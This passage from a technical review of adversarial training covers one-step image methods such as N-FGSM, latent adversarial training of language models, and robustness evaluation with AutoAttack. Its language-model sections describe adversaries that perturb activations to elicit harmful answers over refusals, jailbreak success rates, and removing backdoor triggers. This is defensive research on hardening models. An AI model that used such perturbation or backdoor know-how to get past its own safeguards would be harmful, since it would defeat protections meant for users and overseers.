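De Jorge and colleagues treat the random start as data augmentation, not as part of the attack. An adversary confined to a ball has to divide the radius between noise and attack. If the noise only creates a new training image, it can be larger than the radius, and there is no reason to clip the result around the original image. Their method, N-FGSM, applies the following steps to each batch.

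1. Draw noise η for every colour value, uniformly between −k and k. The default k is 2ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + η.
3. Take one step from the noisy image: $x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. The default α is ε.
4. Update the network on x′ with the original label.

A colour value can change by up to k + α, which is 3ε with the default settings, or 24/255 for a radius of 8/255. The typical change is smaller. The mean squared change per value is k²/3 + α², which gives a root-mean-square change of about 12/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM and 7/255 for RS-FGSM.

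Clipping would undo much of the step. If ε is 8 levels and the noise has raised a colour value by 14, a step up brings the total change to 22 and a step down brings it to 6. Clipping changes these to 8 and 6, so the gradient's sign hardly matters. Averaged over uniform noise with k = 2ε, clipping removes exactly half of the step. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks with and without clipping at 8/255 and found that clipping lowered robust accuracy substantially, and by more as the noise grew. They plot these results without giving the numbers.

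Their other tests separate the effect of the noise from that of the step. They trained all the networks below without clipping, and the robust accuracies (in %) are against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at 8/255.

| Noise, k | Clean, α = ε | Robust, α = ε | Clean, α = 1.25ε | Robust, α = 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 81.54 | 47.93 | 82.81 | 0.00 |
| ε | 81.57 | 48.16 | 77.32 | 49.68 |
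| 2ε | 80.58 | 48.12 | 76.49 | 49.77 |

Quadrupling the noise at the standard step size lowered clean accuracy by one point, while lengthening the step by a quarter, with k = 2ε, lowered it by four. So a perturbation well outside the ball can do little harm to clean accuracy if the excess is mostly random, but does more if the excess is in the adversarial direction. When a multi-step adversary runs without projection, all of the extra distance comes from gradient steps, so the small loss from N-FGSM's noise is little reason to expect a small loss there.

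The noise doesn't have to be bounded. Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, gave 48.3% robust accuracy when its standard deviation matched that of the default uniform noise. But leaving out the projection isn't enough to prevent the collapse. Without noise, training ended at 0% robust accuracy even when de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the step, and a step of 1.25ε needed more noise than 0.5ε.

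### How N-FGSM compares with multi-step PGD

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in %, that de Jorge and colleagues report for a PreActResNet-18, a common small network. The test attack is again PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, but now at the training radius.

| Radius | Clean, N-FGSM | Clean, 10-step PGD | Robust, RS-FGSM | Robust, N-FGSM | Robust, 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
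| 2/255 | 91.48 | 91.25 | 78.64 | 79.43 | 79.47 |
| 4/255 | 88.44 | 88.34 | 66.12 | 67.09 | 68.29 |
| 6/255 | 84.72 | 84.79 | 54.87 | 56.62 | 58.85 |
| 8/255 | 80.58 | 80.71 | 46.08 | 48.12 | 51.33 |
| 10/255 | 75.98 | 76.13 | 0.00 | 41.56 | 45.02 |
| 12/255 | 71.46 | 71.24 | 0.00 | 36.43 | 39.93 |
| 14/255 | 67.11 | 66.70 | 0.00 | 32.11 | 36.02 |
| 16/255 | 63.18 | 62.11 | 0.00 | 27.67 | 32.22 |

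N-FGSM never collapsed, and its clean accuracy stayed within about a point of PGD's. Its robust accuracy was lower than PGD's by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255. Each N-FGSM update takes two forward and backward passes, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell to 44.4%, about the same as GradAlign's 44.1%.

The method also avoided the collapse on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and in ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, though a few settings needed more noise or a shorter step. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.1% robust accuracy, RS-FGSM 16.5% and plain FGSM 0.1%. N-FGSM's advantage over clipped training is therefore small where clipped training doesn't collapse.

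### One-step results from 2025 and 2026

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the adversary alone and change the loss that the network minimises. Write f for the clean logits and f′ for the logits on the perturbed image. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them is never more than 1/2, so

$$L(f') \;\le\; L(f) + (f'-f)^{\top}\nabla_f L(f) + \tfrac14\,\|f'-f\|_2^2 .$$

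Training minimises the right side. For example, if the first class is correct and the perturbation changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the true loss is 0.69 and the bound is 1.37. The bound overstates the damage, so minimising it pushes the network to keep its logits steady under perturbation.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same training settings. For every one-step method, they averaged the network's weights over training. This can improve robustness considerably, so the fair multi-step baseline is PGD training with the same averaging. The table shows accuracies (%) from both papers for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Bound" means that You and Lee's loss replaced the usual one throughout training.

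| Source | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and Lee | RS-FGSM | 84.32 | 43.34 | 0.86 |
| | RS-FGSM, bound | 71.13 | 38.48 | 1.16 |
| | N-FGSM | 81.21 | 45.17 | 0.58 |
| | N-FGSM, bound | 80.76 | 47.00 | 0.70 |
| | 10-step PGD | 81.53 | 48.33 | 2.34 |
| | 10-step PGD, bound | 80.24 | 49.91 | 2.64 |
| Pan and Yao | RS-FGSM | 77.66 | 43.09 | 0.53 |
| | N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 0.54 |
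| | PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 1.95 |

The bound closed more than half the gap between N-FGSM and ordinary PGD training, but PGD gained almost as much from it, so the gap stayed at about three points when both used the bound. The bound made RS-FGSM worse on both measures. You and Lee suggest that RS-FGSM's perturbations are often misleading and that the bound flattens the loss around them. Projection alone can't explain why RS-FGSM got worse, because PGD also projects and still improved.

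In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was 2.7 points lower than PGD's and its clean accuracy 3.8 points lower, but it took just over a quarter of the training time. RS-FGSM's robust accuracy varied far more between runs than N-FGSM's, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points against 0.4.

Other datasets are less kind to N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues used one configuration per method across several datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, N-FGSM had 74.9% clean accuracy and only 1.9% under AutoAttack. Their own method, SORA, reached 84.9% and 35.5%. SORA also leaves out the clipping to the ball and keeps only the pixel range. It starts with noise of up to ε and draws a separate step length for each colour value, between 0 and

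$$\alpha^{*}=\min\!\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big).$$

Here v is a running average that compares the gradient after the step with the gradient before it. When the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1 and the limit is 2ε. When v is 0.5, the limit is 0.04, or about 10/255. The adversary therefore takes shorter steps when the loss is strongly curved, where a long step might overshoot the maximum. On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at 2ε for almost all of training, but on PathMNIST it kept changing. Without this adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. N-FGSM and SORA can both change a colour value by up to 3ε, so their different results on PathMNIST must come from how they choose changes within that range.

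One-step training can also do well inside the ball. Pan's method takes one step from a random start, clips the result to the ball, and penalises differences between the clean and perturbed logits. After each epoch it checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If that accuracy is more than 8 points below its best, the method resets the network to the running average of its weights, which collapses much more slowly than the current weights. It reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took about half the time. Two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none of four did with them, though Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

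*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports avoiding the collapse at 8/255 without any noise, by adapting the norm that shapes the step. Strong noise and unclipped perturbations therefore seem unnecessary at that radius. Clipping does the most harm when the noise is so strong that it cancels the step.

### Perturbations from a generator network

A second neural network can replace the gradient search. This generator, G, takes an image and outputs a perturbation, and its own training raises the classifier's loss while the classifier learns to withstand it. The generator needs a limit on size for the same reasons as any other adversary. One way is to squash its output:

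$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\tanh\big(G(x)\big).$$

Writing each coordinate of the perturbation as ε·tanh(w), with w unconstrained, keeps the perturbation inside the ℓ∞ ball without projection. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses tanh in the same way to keep pixels in range. However, learning slows near the boundary, because when a coordinate reaches 0.99ε, the gradient that passes back through tanh is only about 2% of its value at zero.

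The generator can also be trained without projection, as a penalised adversary that maximises the loss minus γ times the squared length of its output. With either projection or a penalty, the generator has to predict a perturbation from what it learned on other images, whereas PGD computes the gradient for the current image at each step. A classifier might therefore learn to resist little besides its own generator, much as an FGSM-trained network can learn to resist only FGSM.

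You and Lee describe one method of this kind, FGSM-SDI (2022), which trains a generator together with the classifier to tailor perturbations to each image. They group it with methods that give a one-step attack a better starting point, so the generator assists the gradient step but doesn't fully replace it. Neither their experiments nor Pan and Yao's benchmark includes FGSM-SDI, so there is no matched comparison with N-FGSM or PGD training.

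## Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An adversary can raise a pixel in an image from 0.50 to 0.53, but it can't take a similarly small gradient step on text because it can only replace one token with another. It can try different replacements, but that is slow because the model has to process every candidate.

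A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Every later layer adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its values, the activations, vary continuously, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Some methods perturb the embeddings, while latent adversarial training usually perturbs the activations between later layers.

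The radius is harder to choose here than for images, because nobody can look at an altered activation and tell whether the sentence still means the same thing, whereas a person can confirm that a photograph altered by 8/255 still matches its label. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out that many altered activations don't correspond to any sentence. Their perturbations are meant to prepare the model for failures that its developers haven't foreseen. The ball isn't a threat model, since the attackers they have in mind can't reach the activations. They concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they have no principled way to choose it.

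### Text classifiers

Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced FreeLB, an early adversarial training method for language models, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text. FreeLB takes several gradient steps on the embeddings inside a norm ball. It updates the model with the parameter gradients averaged over all the steps, so the passes needed for the search also train the model. Zhu and colleagues reported higher scores on clean language-understanding tests, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy. Li and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, adapted FreeLB to defend against word substitutions by loosening its norm bound and giving the search more steps. Both changes let the perturbation move further from the original embeddings.

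In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several places to apply the perturbation in current language models. They trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them with an attack that uses gradients to choose ten tokens to append to a review. The table shows clean accuracy and the attack's success rate, both in %.

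| Training adversary | Llama 3.1 8B, clean | Attack success | Qwen 2.5 3B, clean | Attack success | Pythia 1.4B, clean | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Changes the text | 100 | 58 | 96 | 35 | 100 | 19 |
| Perturbs embeddings | 98 | 8 | 97 | 35 | 98 | 19 |
| Perturbs a hidden layer | 95 | 2 | 95 | 10 | 96 | 14 |
| Perturbs a hidden layer, cheaper version | 98 | 15 | 98 | 26 | 94 | 33 |

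Perturbing a hidden layer gave the most robust classifier on all three models and lowered clean accuracy by one to five points. On Llama, it also took less than a twentieth of the computation needed to train on altered text. But the attack tests used only 100 reviews, so small differences in robustness are unreliable. The comparison with perturbing embeddings is also confounded, because He and colleagues updated all the parameters in the hidden-layer version but only small added matrices in the embedding version.

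By trying combinations of layer and radius, He and colleagues found that the best settings for the hidden-layer adversary were a radius of 1.0 at layer 4 of Llama, 1.5 at layer 8 of Qwen and 0.5 at layer 4 of Pythia. This adversary took eight steps, each a fifth of the radius, which is enough to reach the boundary from the centre and move some way along it. The embedding adversary had a radius of 0.05 and took ten steps of 0.005. If those steps had a fixed length and started from the clean embeddings, they could only just reach the boundary, so projection would never have changed the perturbation.

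Robustness inside these norm balls doesn't always carry over to real text. On a password-checking task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, the Pythia classifier trained with hidden-layer perturbations had 100% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on altered text cut the attack's success rate to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the added text is about as long as the input.

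Casper and colleagues found that perturbing hidden layers had a much smaller advantage in a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured than in their ImageNet experiment. For the text classifier, they measured the area under the curve of clean performance against robustness to attacks written by people. Perturbing the third of 24 layers improved this area by 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. In the ImageNet experiment, the corresponding advantage over perturbing pixels was 68%, measured on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

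The lower-compute version in the table freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer. It also runs the adversary's search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed. Together these changes cut computation by an average of 29.6% compared with ordinary latent training. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the neurons raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%. Perturbations found on such a reduced copy evidently no longer worked well against the full model.

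### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

A model that writes text can fail in more ways than a classifier, so the adversary's goal matters more. Let h(x) be the activations for a prompt x at the chosen layer, and let c be the reply that the model should give. The untargeted objective of Casper and colleagues is the usual min-max problem with the perturbation moved inside the network:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,h(x)+\delta,\,c)\Big].$$

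They clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest unperturbed activations in the batch, a rough equivalent of the pixel range.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a particular bad reply to aim for. For a harmful request, c is a refusal and r is a harmful answer. The adversary looks for the perturbation that minimises

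$$-\log P(r\mid h(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c\mid h(x)+\delta)\big).$$

The first term trains the perturbation to make the harmful answer likely, and the second trains it to make the refusal unlikely. The model then trains on the same loss with r and c swapped, while the perturbation stays in place.

Untargeted and targeted adversaries can select different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation gives the refusal a probability of 0.1, the harmful answer 0.05 and gibberish the rest, while another gives the refusal 0.4 and the harmful answer 0.5. An untargeted adversary selects the first because it raises the loss on the refusal to 2.3, compared with 0.9 for the second. A targeted adversary selects the second because its objective is lower there, at 1.2 compared with 3.1 for the first. Some of the training against an untargeted adversary may therefore go toward preventing gibberish.

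Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted and untargeted versions on Llama 3 8B. The untargeted version reduced general performance less. It was about as robust as the targeted version, or slightly less robust, against four of the six attacks, but much less robust against the other two.

A model trained only to refuse could learn to refuse everything, so the training loss also includes harmless requests without perturbation. On these requests, Sheshadri and colleagues either trained the model on good answers or penalised it for departing from the original model's predictions. They found that the penalty generally worked better.

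### A radius of 6.0, 16 steps and four places in the network

Sheshadri and colleagues used PGD in an ℓ2 ball and perturbed only the prompt's activations. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method as a baseline for their own defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*.

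1. Add a perturbation to the residual stream at four places: the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. Take 16 PGD steps with a learning rate of 0.001 to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, keeping the ℓ2 norm below 6.0.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and take four gradient steps on small matrices added to the model's weights, to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
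4. Continue in this way for 500 training steps.

If each place has its own limit of 6.0, as in the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, the total perturbation can be much larger. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so four perturbations of length 6.0 in the same direction would add up to a length of 24 by layer 24, even if the layers in between did not amplify them.

But the search may never reach the limit of 6.0. If each step is 0.001 times the raw gradient, 16 steps from the clean activations can reach that length only if the gradients have an average length of at least 375. An optimiser such as Adam changes each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 16 steps would change it by about 0.016 at most. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models tested, uses 4,096 numbers per token, so the perturbation of one token would have a length of at most about 1. If the 6.0 limit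 applies to the whole prompt, the search could reach it only on prompts of about 35 tokens or more.

Assogba and colleagues don't specify how the gradient is scaled, where the search starts or whether the limit applies to each token separately, so it is unclear whether the radius of 6.0 limited the search. The search may have run out of steps before reaching that radius, in which case a radius of 60 would have given the same model. Anyone reproducing the method could check this by recording the length of the perturbations at the end of each search. If most are well below the radius, changing the radius will have little effect.

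Their objective also discourages the harmful answer differently from that of Sheshadri and colleagues. It subtracts the loss on that answer, so the model can keep improving its score by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. Lowering the answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves this objective by 4.6, but improves the loss of Sheshadri and colleagues by only 0.01. The extra pressure could make the model change more than it needs to.

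### Setting the radius

A radius that works at one layer may be wrong for another because activations differ in scale. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1. A perturbation that moves either one by 1 has the same ℓ2 norm, but that is a tenth of the first activation's usual variation and ten times the second's. This problem doesn't arise with pixels because they all share the same range.

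One remedy is to divide each activation by its typical variation before measuring distance. Casper and colleagues tried this kind of normalised distance and found no clear difference in results.

In an experiment on making Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues rotated and rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance, then limited the size of the perturbation in that space. One test measures how much the model still knows when the prompt includes a summary of the books. With the limit applied to the original activations, latent adversarial training lowered this score from 0.116 to 0.039, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. With the limit applied to the rescaled activations, the score fell only from 0.130 to 0.119, and MMLU accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.0%.

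Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as weaker forgetting with smaller drawbacks. However, the second experiment also trained fewer parameters, and the rescaled adversary may have been weaker, since nothing shows that the two balls allowed equally strong perturbations.

A radius that is too large can make the task impossible, as it can with images. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with a method that removes hazardous knowledge by scrambling the model's activations at one layer whenever the model reads hazardous text. When they placed the adversary two layers earlier, they had to use a smaller radius so that it didn't prevent the model from forgetting. They got the best results with the adversary one layer before the scrambled one. A radius of zero is ordinary fine-tuning, so a very small radius probably adds little robustness.

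Between these extremes, researchers choose the radius by trial. Sheshadri and colleagues swept over radii in every experiment and found that the layers, the dataset and the radius all strongly influenced the results. The best radius depends on the layer, so the two should be varied together. Casper and colleagues trained at several radii and plotted clean performance against robustness at different points in each run, which shows the trade-off better than a single setting. They also trained with random perturbations of the same norm. If these work as well as the adversary's perturbations, the benefit comes from noise and the search is unnecessary.

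### Robustness, general ability and needless refusals

The best data on all three come from Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B. They compared the original model with one trained to refuse harmful requests and another given the same training while adversaries perturbed its embeddings and hidden layers. They measured needless refusals using harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Higher is better in the first three rows, and lower is better in the last two.

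| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy, % | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench), 0 to 1 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered, % | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attack success, average of six tests, % | 19.6 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Attack success, worst of six tests, % | 48.8 | 14.3 | 6.8 |

Training against the adversaries cut the average attack success rate by more than two thirds compared with refusal training alone, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. It caused almost no needless refusals, although the count matched stock phrases and would miss refusals worded differently. It took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models by hand and still found prompts that got past the training.

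This comparison doesn't separate the embedding adversary from the hidden-layer one, but one Llama 2 7B model was trained with the embedding adversary alone. Adding the hidden-layer adversary gave the best robustness on average. The original model answered 97.6% of harmless requests, the embedding-only version 94.4% and the combined version 96.2%. The standard errors for the two trained versions were 2.8 and 1.6 points respectively, so these figures don't show that the hidden-layer adversary reduces needless refusals. A rival method that trains on adversarial text needed over 700 times as many passes as the combined version.

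Assogba and colleagues report a larger loss of general ability. On Llama 3.1 8B, their version of latent training was about as safe as their own defence, which adjusts activations while the model is running, but it kept markedly less of the model's general ability, measured as an average of scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. On the other three models, latent training achieved greater safety than their defence could. They describe one setting for all four models, which includes layer 24. That layer is almost at the end of the smallest model, which has 26 layers, but only a little past the middle of another, which has 42. Tuning the layers and radii for each model might have reduced the loss.

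Latent training also helps against backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Developers can't easily train on a trigger they don't know, but a targeted adversary only needs examples of the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the safety of replies from five models with backdoors. For one of them, ordinary preference training raised the score with the trigger present from −6.95 to −1.27, and adding the latent adversary raised it to 2.78. Without the trigger, the model scored 4.13 after ordinary preference training and only slightly lower, 3.92, with the adversary added.

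Untargeted training is less dependable for removing backdoors. In Casper and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B, perturbing a hidden layer removed backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, fine-tuning on clean text made the backdoor stronger. This happened with random perturbations as well as with adversarial ones in the embeddings or a hidden layer.

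Latent adversarial training makes unlearned knowledge harder to recover but doesn't erase it. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained models on two examples of hazardous biology or cybersecurity text that the models had been trained to forget. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without a latent adversary and 59.9% in those trained with one.

### Limiting the loss instead of the distance

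Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, turn the adversary's problem around. Their aim is to make a model answer equally well however a user phrases a question. In tests on Llama 2 13B, the phrasing that got the worst answer tended to be further from the original question in activation space, though the correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was only 0.36. Their adversary therefore looks for the longest perturbation that leaves the loss almost unchanged:

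$$\max_\delta \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |L(\theta,h(x)+\delta,y)-L(\theta,h(x),y)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here y is a good answer to the question and ε limits the change in loss. A paraphrase may change the activations a lot, but it shouldn't make a good answer much less likely. There is no simple formula for projecting onto this set, so Fu and Barez use a penalty whose weight λ rises when the loss has increased by more than ε and falls otherwise.

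The limit on loss doesn't necessarily limit the distance. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit of movement in one direction and doesn't change in another. With a limit of ε = 0.1, the adversary can move 0.033 in the first direction and any distance in the second. Fu and Barez found that during training, the perturbations grew steadily throughout the search at about the same rate for limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so the number of steps seems to have determined their length.

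The evaluation used 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and a judge model compared the answers with GPT-4's. The worst-case win rate takes the lowest score among the phrasings of each question. On Llama 3 8B, it was 1.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.0% after latent training in a norm ball and 2.0% with the new method. On Mistral 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.0%, 1.4% and 1.6%. The new method's average win rate was higher than that of norm-ball training by 0.5 points on Llama and 2.0 points on Mistral.

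Limiting the loss also seemed to preserve general ability better. Across six standard tests, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57.0% with the norm ball and 60.4% with the limit on loss. But the norm ball's lower average came from a single test of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.8%. On the other five tests, its average matched that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the drop could be an accident of that training run.

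Fu and Barez also removed the limit by fixing λ at zero, so the adversary made the perturbation as long as it could in the steps available. The worst-case win rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 5.0% to 1.6% and the average from 17.9% to 16.7%, while the win rate on the original wording hardly changed. This is weak evidence that a limit helps, because the full method scored 5.0% here but 2.0% in the main comparison on the same model, an unexplained gap almost as large as the effect of removing the limit. The unlimited adversary also maximized the perturbation's length rather than the loss, so the result may not carry over to latent PGD without a projection.

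## Comparing models trained against different adversaries

Image classifiers are easier to compare than language models because they share a pixel range and standard test attacks. A fair comparison between a network trained inside a norm ball and one trained without a ball has five steps:

1. Match the training budgets, and keep the architecture, data and number of search steps the same.
2. Measure robust accuracy over a range of radii and in at least two norms.
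3. Attack both networks with the same strong ensemble of attacks.
4. Look for gradient masking in both, and design a special attack for any network that shows it.
5. Save the perturbed images and measure the perturbations with separate code.

### Matching the budgets

Sinha and colleagues train the penalised network first. They then run its adversary on the finished network, collect the perturbation δᵢ for each of the n training images, and use the mean square to set the ℓ2 radius for PGD training:

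$$\varepsilon^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\delta_i\|_2^2.$$

For perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, the mean square is 0.78 and the radius is 0.88. The match leaves several things unequal:

- **The spread over images.** PGD can now move three of the four images further than the penalised adversary did, but the fourth only about half as far.
- **The worst-case loss.** An ideal adversary with an average budget can still raise the loss at least as much as one limited to the matching ball.
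- **The history.** When Sinha and colleagues attacked differently trained networks with the same penalty, the mean squared perturbation differed by orders of magnitude. The matched radius therefore depends on the finished network as well as on γ, and the perturbations may have been much larger or smaller earlier in training.
- **Other norms.** Two perturbations with the same ℓ2 length can have very different largest pixel changes.

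The mean square also includes random noise, which isn't part of the attack. More than half of N-FGSM's mean square comes from noise, so matching PGD's mean square to that of N-FGSM at 8/255 would mean training PGD at about 12/255, which lowers its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than nine points. Matching only the gradient steps is fairer when an adversary adds noise.

Methods trained with equal budgets can also differ in clean accuracy, by several points on CIFAR-10. The best remedy is to train each method at several strengths and compare networks with similar clean accuracy, as in the comparison of max-margin and PGD training above.

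### Robustness–perturbation curves

Let d(x) be the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify x, with d(x) = 0 if the clean answer is already wrong. The robustness–perturbation curve gives the robust accuracy at every radius:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\text{share of test images with } d(x)>\varepsilon.$$

If five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the curve starts at 80%, the clean accuracy, and falls to 60% at a radius of 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.

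A fixed-radius attack such as PGD gives one point on this curve and must be rerun for each additional point. A minimum-norm attack estimates d(x) directly, so one run per image gives the whole curve. Because the attack may miss a shorter perturbation, it can overestimate d(x) but never underestimate it, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

Using several attacks gives a closer estimate of the minimum distance, because the smallest distance found for each image can be kept. If one attack finds distances of 0.6 and 0.9 for two images and another finds 0.8 and 0.5, the best estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines attacks this way, using a pool of seven minimum-norm methods that includes DDN. It counts each forward or backward pass as a query, and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the estimate most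 per query. The ensembles use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

The following figures are invented, to show how two networks can swap rank. Accuracies are in %.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 92 | 74 | 44 | 16 | 0 |
| Network B | 84 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 0 |

A leads by 8 points at radius 0.5, and B leads by 10 at radius 1.5. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under both curves is the same, so averaging over all radii would show no difference. We therefore have to use the threat model to decide which radii matter. Like A, Sinha and colleagues' penalty-trained networks had their advantage at small radii.

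Scionis and colleagues found a similar crossing between two real CIFAR-10 networks. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.1% robust accuracy and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger radii. Over the whole curve, the network trained against all three scored slightly higher, at 60.4 against 59.5. The score is the area under a network's curve divided by the area for an imaginary network whose distance on each image is the largest that any tested network achieved.

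Changing the ℓ2 radius moved 17 of the paper's 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five ranks. For ℓ∞, the paper shows only one pair of networks whose curves cross beyond the standard radius, so ℓ∞ rankings are probably more stable at large radii.

To save computation, they also suggest rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older network's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new network's curve. But the older network's curve is also an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it further. The rejection is therefore safe only if the ensemble works about equally well on both networks.

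### Testing in more than one norm

The test norm can change the ranking even more than the radius can. Scionis and colleagues tested these CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same source. Robust accuracies are percentages.

| Network | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in ℓ1 | 52.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 |
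| ResNet-18, trained in ℓ2 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.1 |
| ResNet-18, trained in ℓ∞ | 5.3 | 65.7 | 57.6 |

A comparison of an ℓ2 penalty with an ℓ∞ ball should test both norms, and ideally a third that neither adversary used. The results table needs a separate column for each norm, because worst-case accuracy over many attacks may not distinguish the networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

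Detecting small differences also requires enough images. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference unless the evaluation uses the same images for both networks and compares the results image by image.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It counts an image as robust only if all four of these attacks fail:

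- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted logit ratio, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that aims at the same number of wrong classes and treats the boundary with each as locally flat.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

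In symbols, the untargeted logit ratio is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, it is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that can defeat cross-entropy.

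Researchers stopped using plain PGD as the standard test mainly because they had to choose its settings for each defence, and because a single attack can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the targeted logit ratio loss. On another, FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

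Some of these networks were trained against the adversaries compared here. The table gives accuracies in % at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and ℓ2 radius 0.5.

| Training | Norm | Clean | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | ℓ∞ | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.04 |
| Max-margin | ℓ∞ | 84.36 | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.44 |
| PGD (Engstrom and colleagues) | ℓ2 | 90.83 | 70.11 | 69.62 | 69.24 |
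| DDN | ℓ2 | 89.05 | 67.6 | 66.59 | 66.44 |
| Max-margin | ℓ2 | 88.02 | 66.18 | 66.21 | 66.09 |

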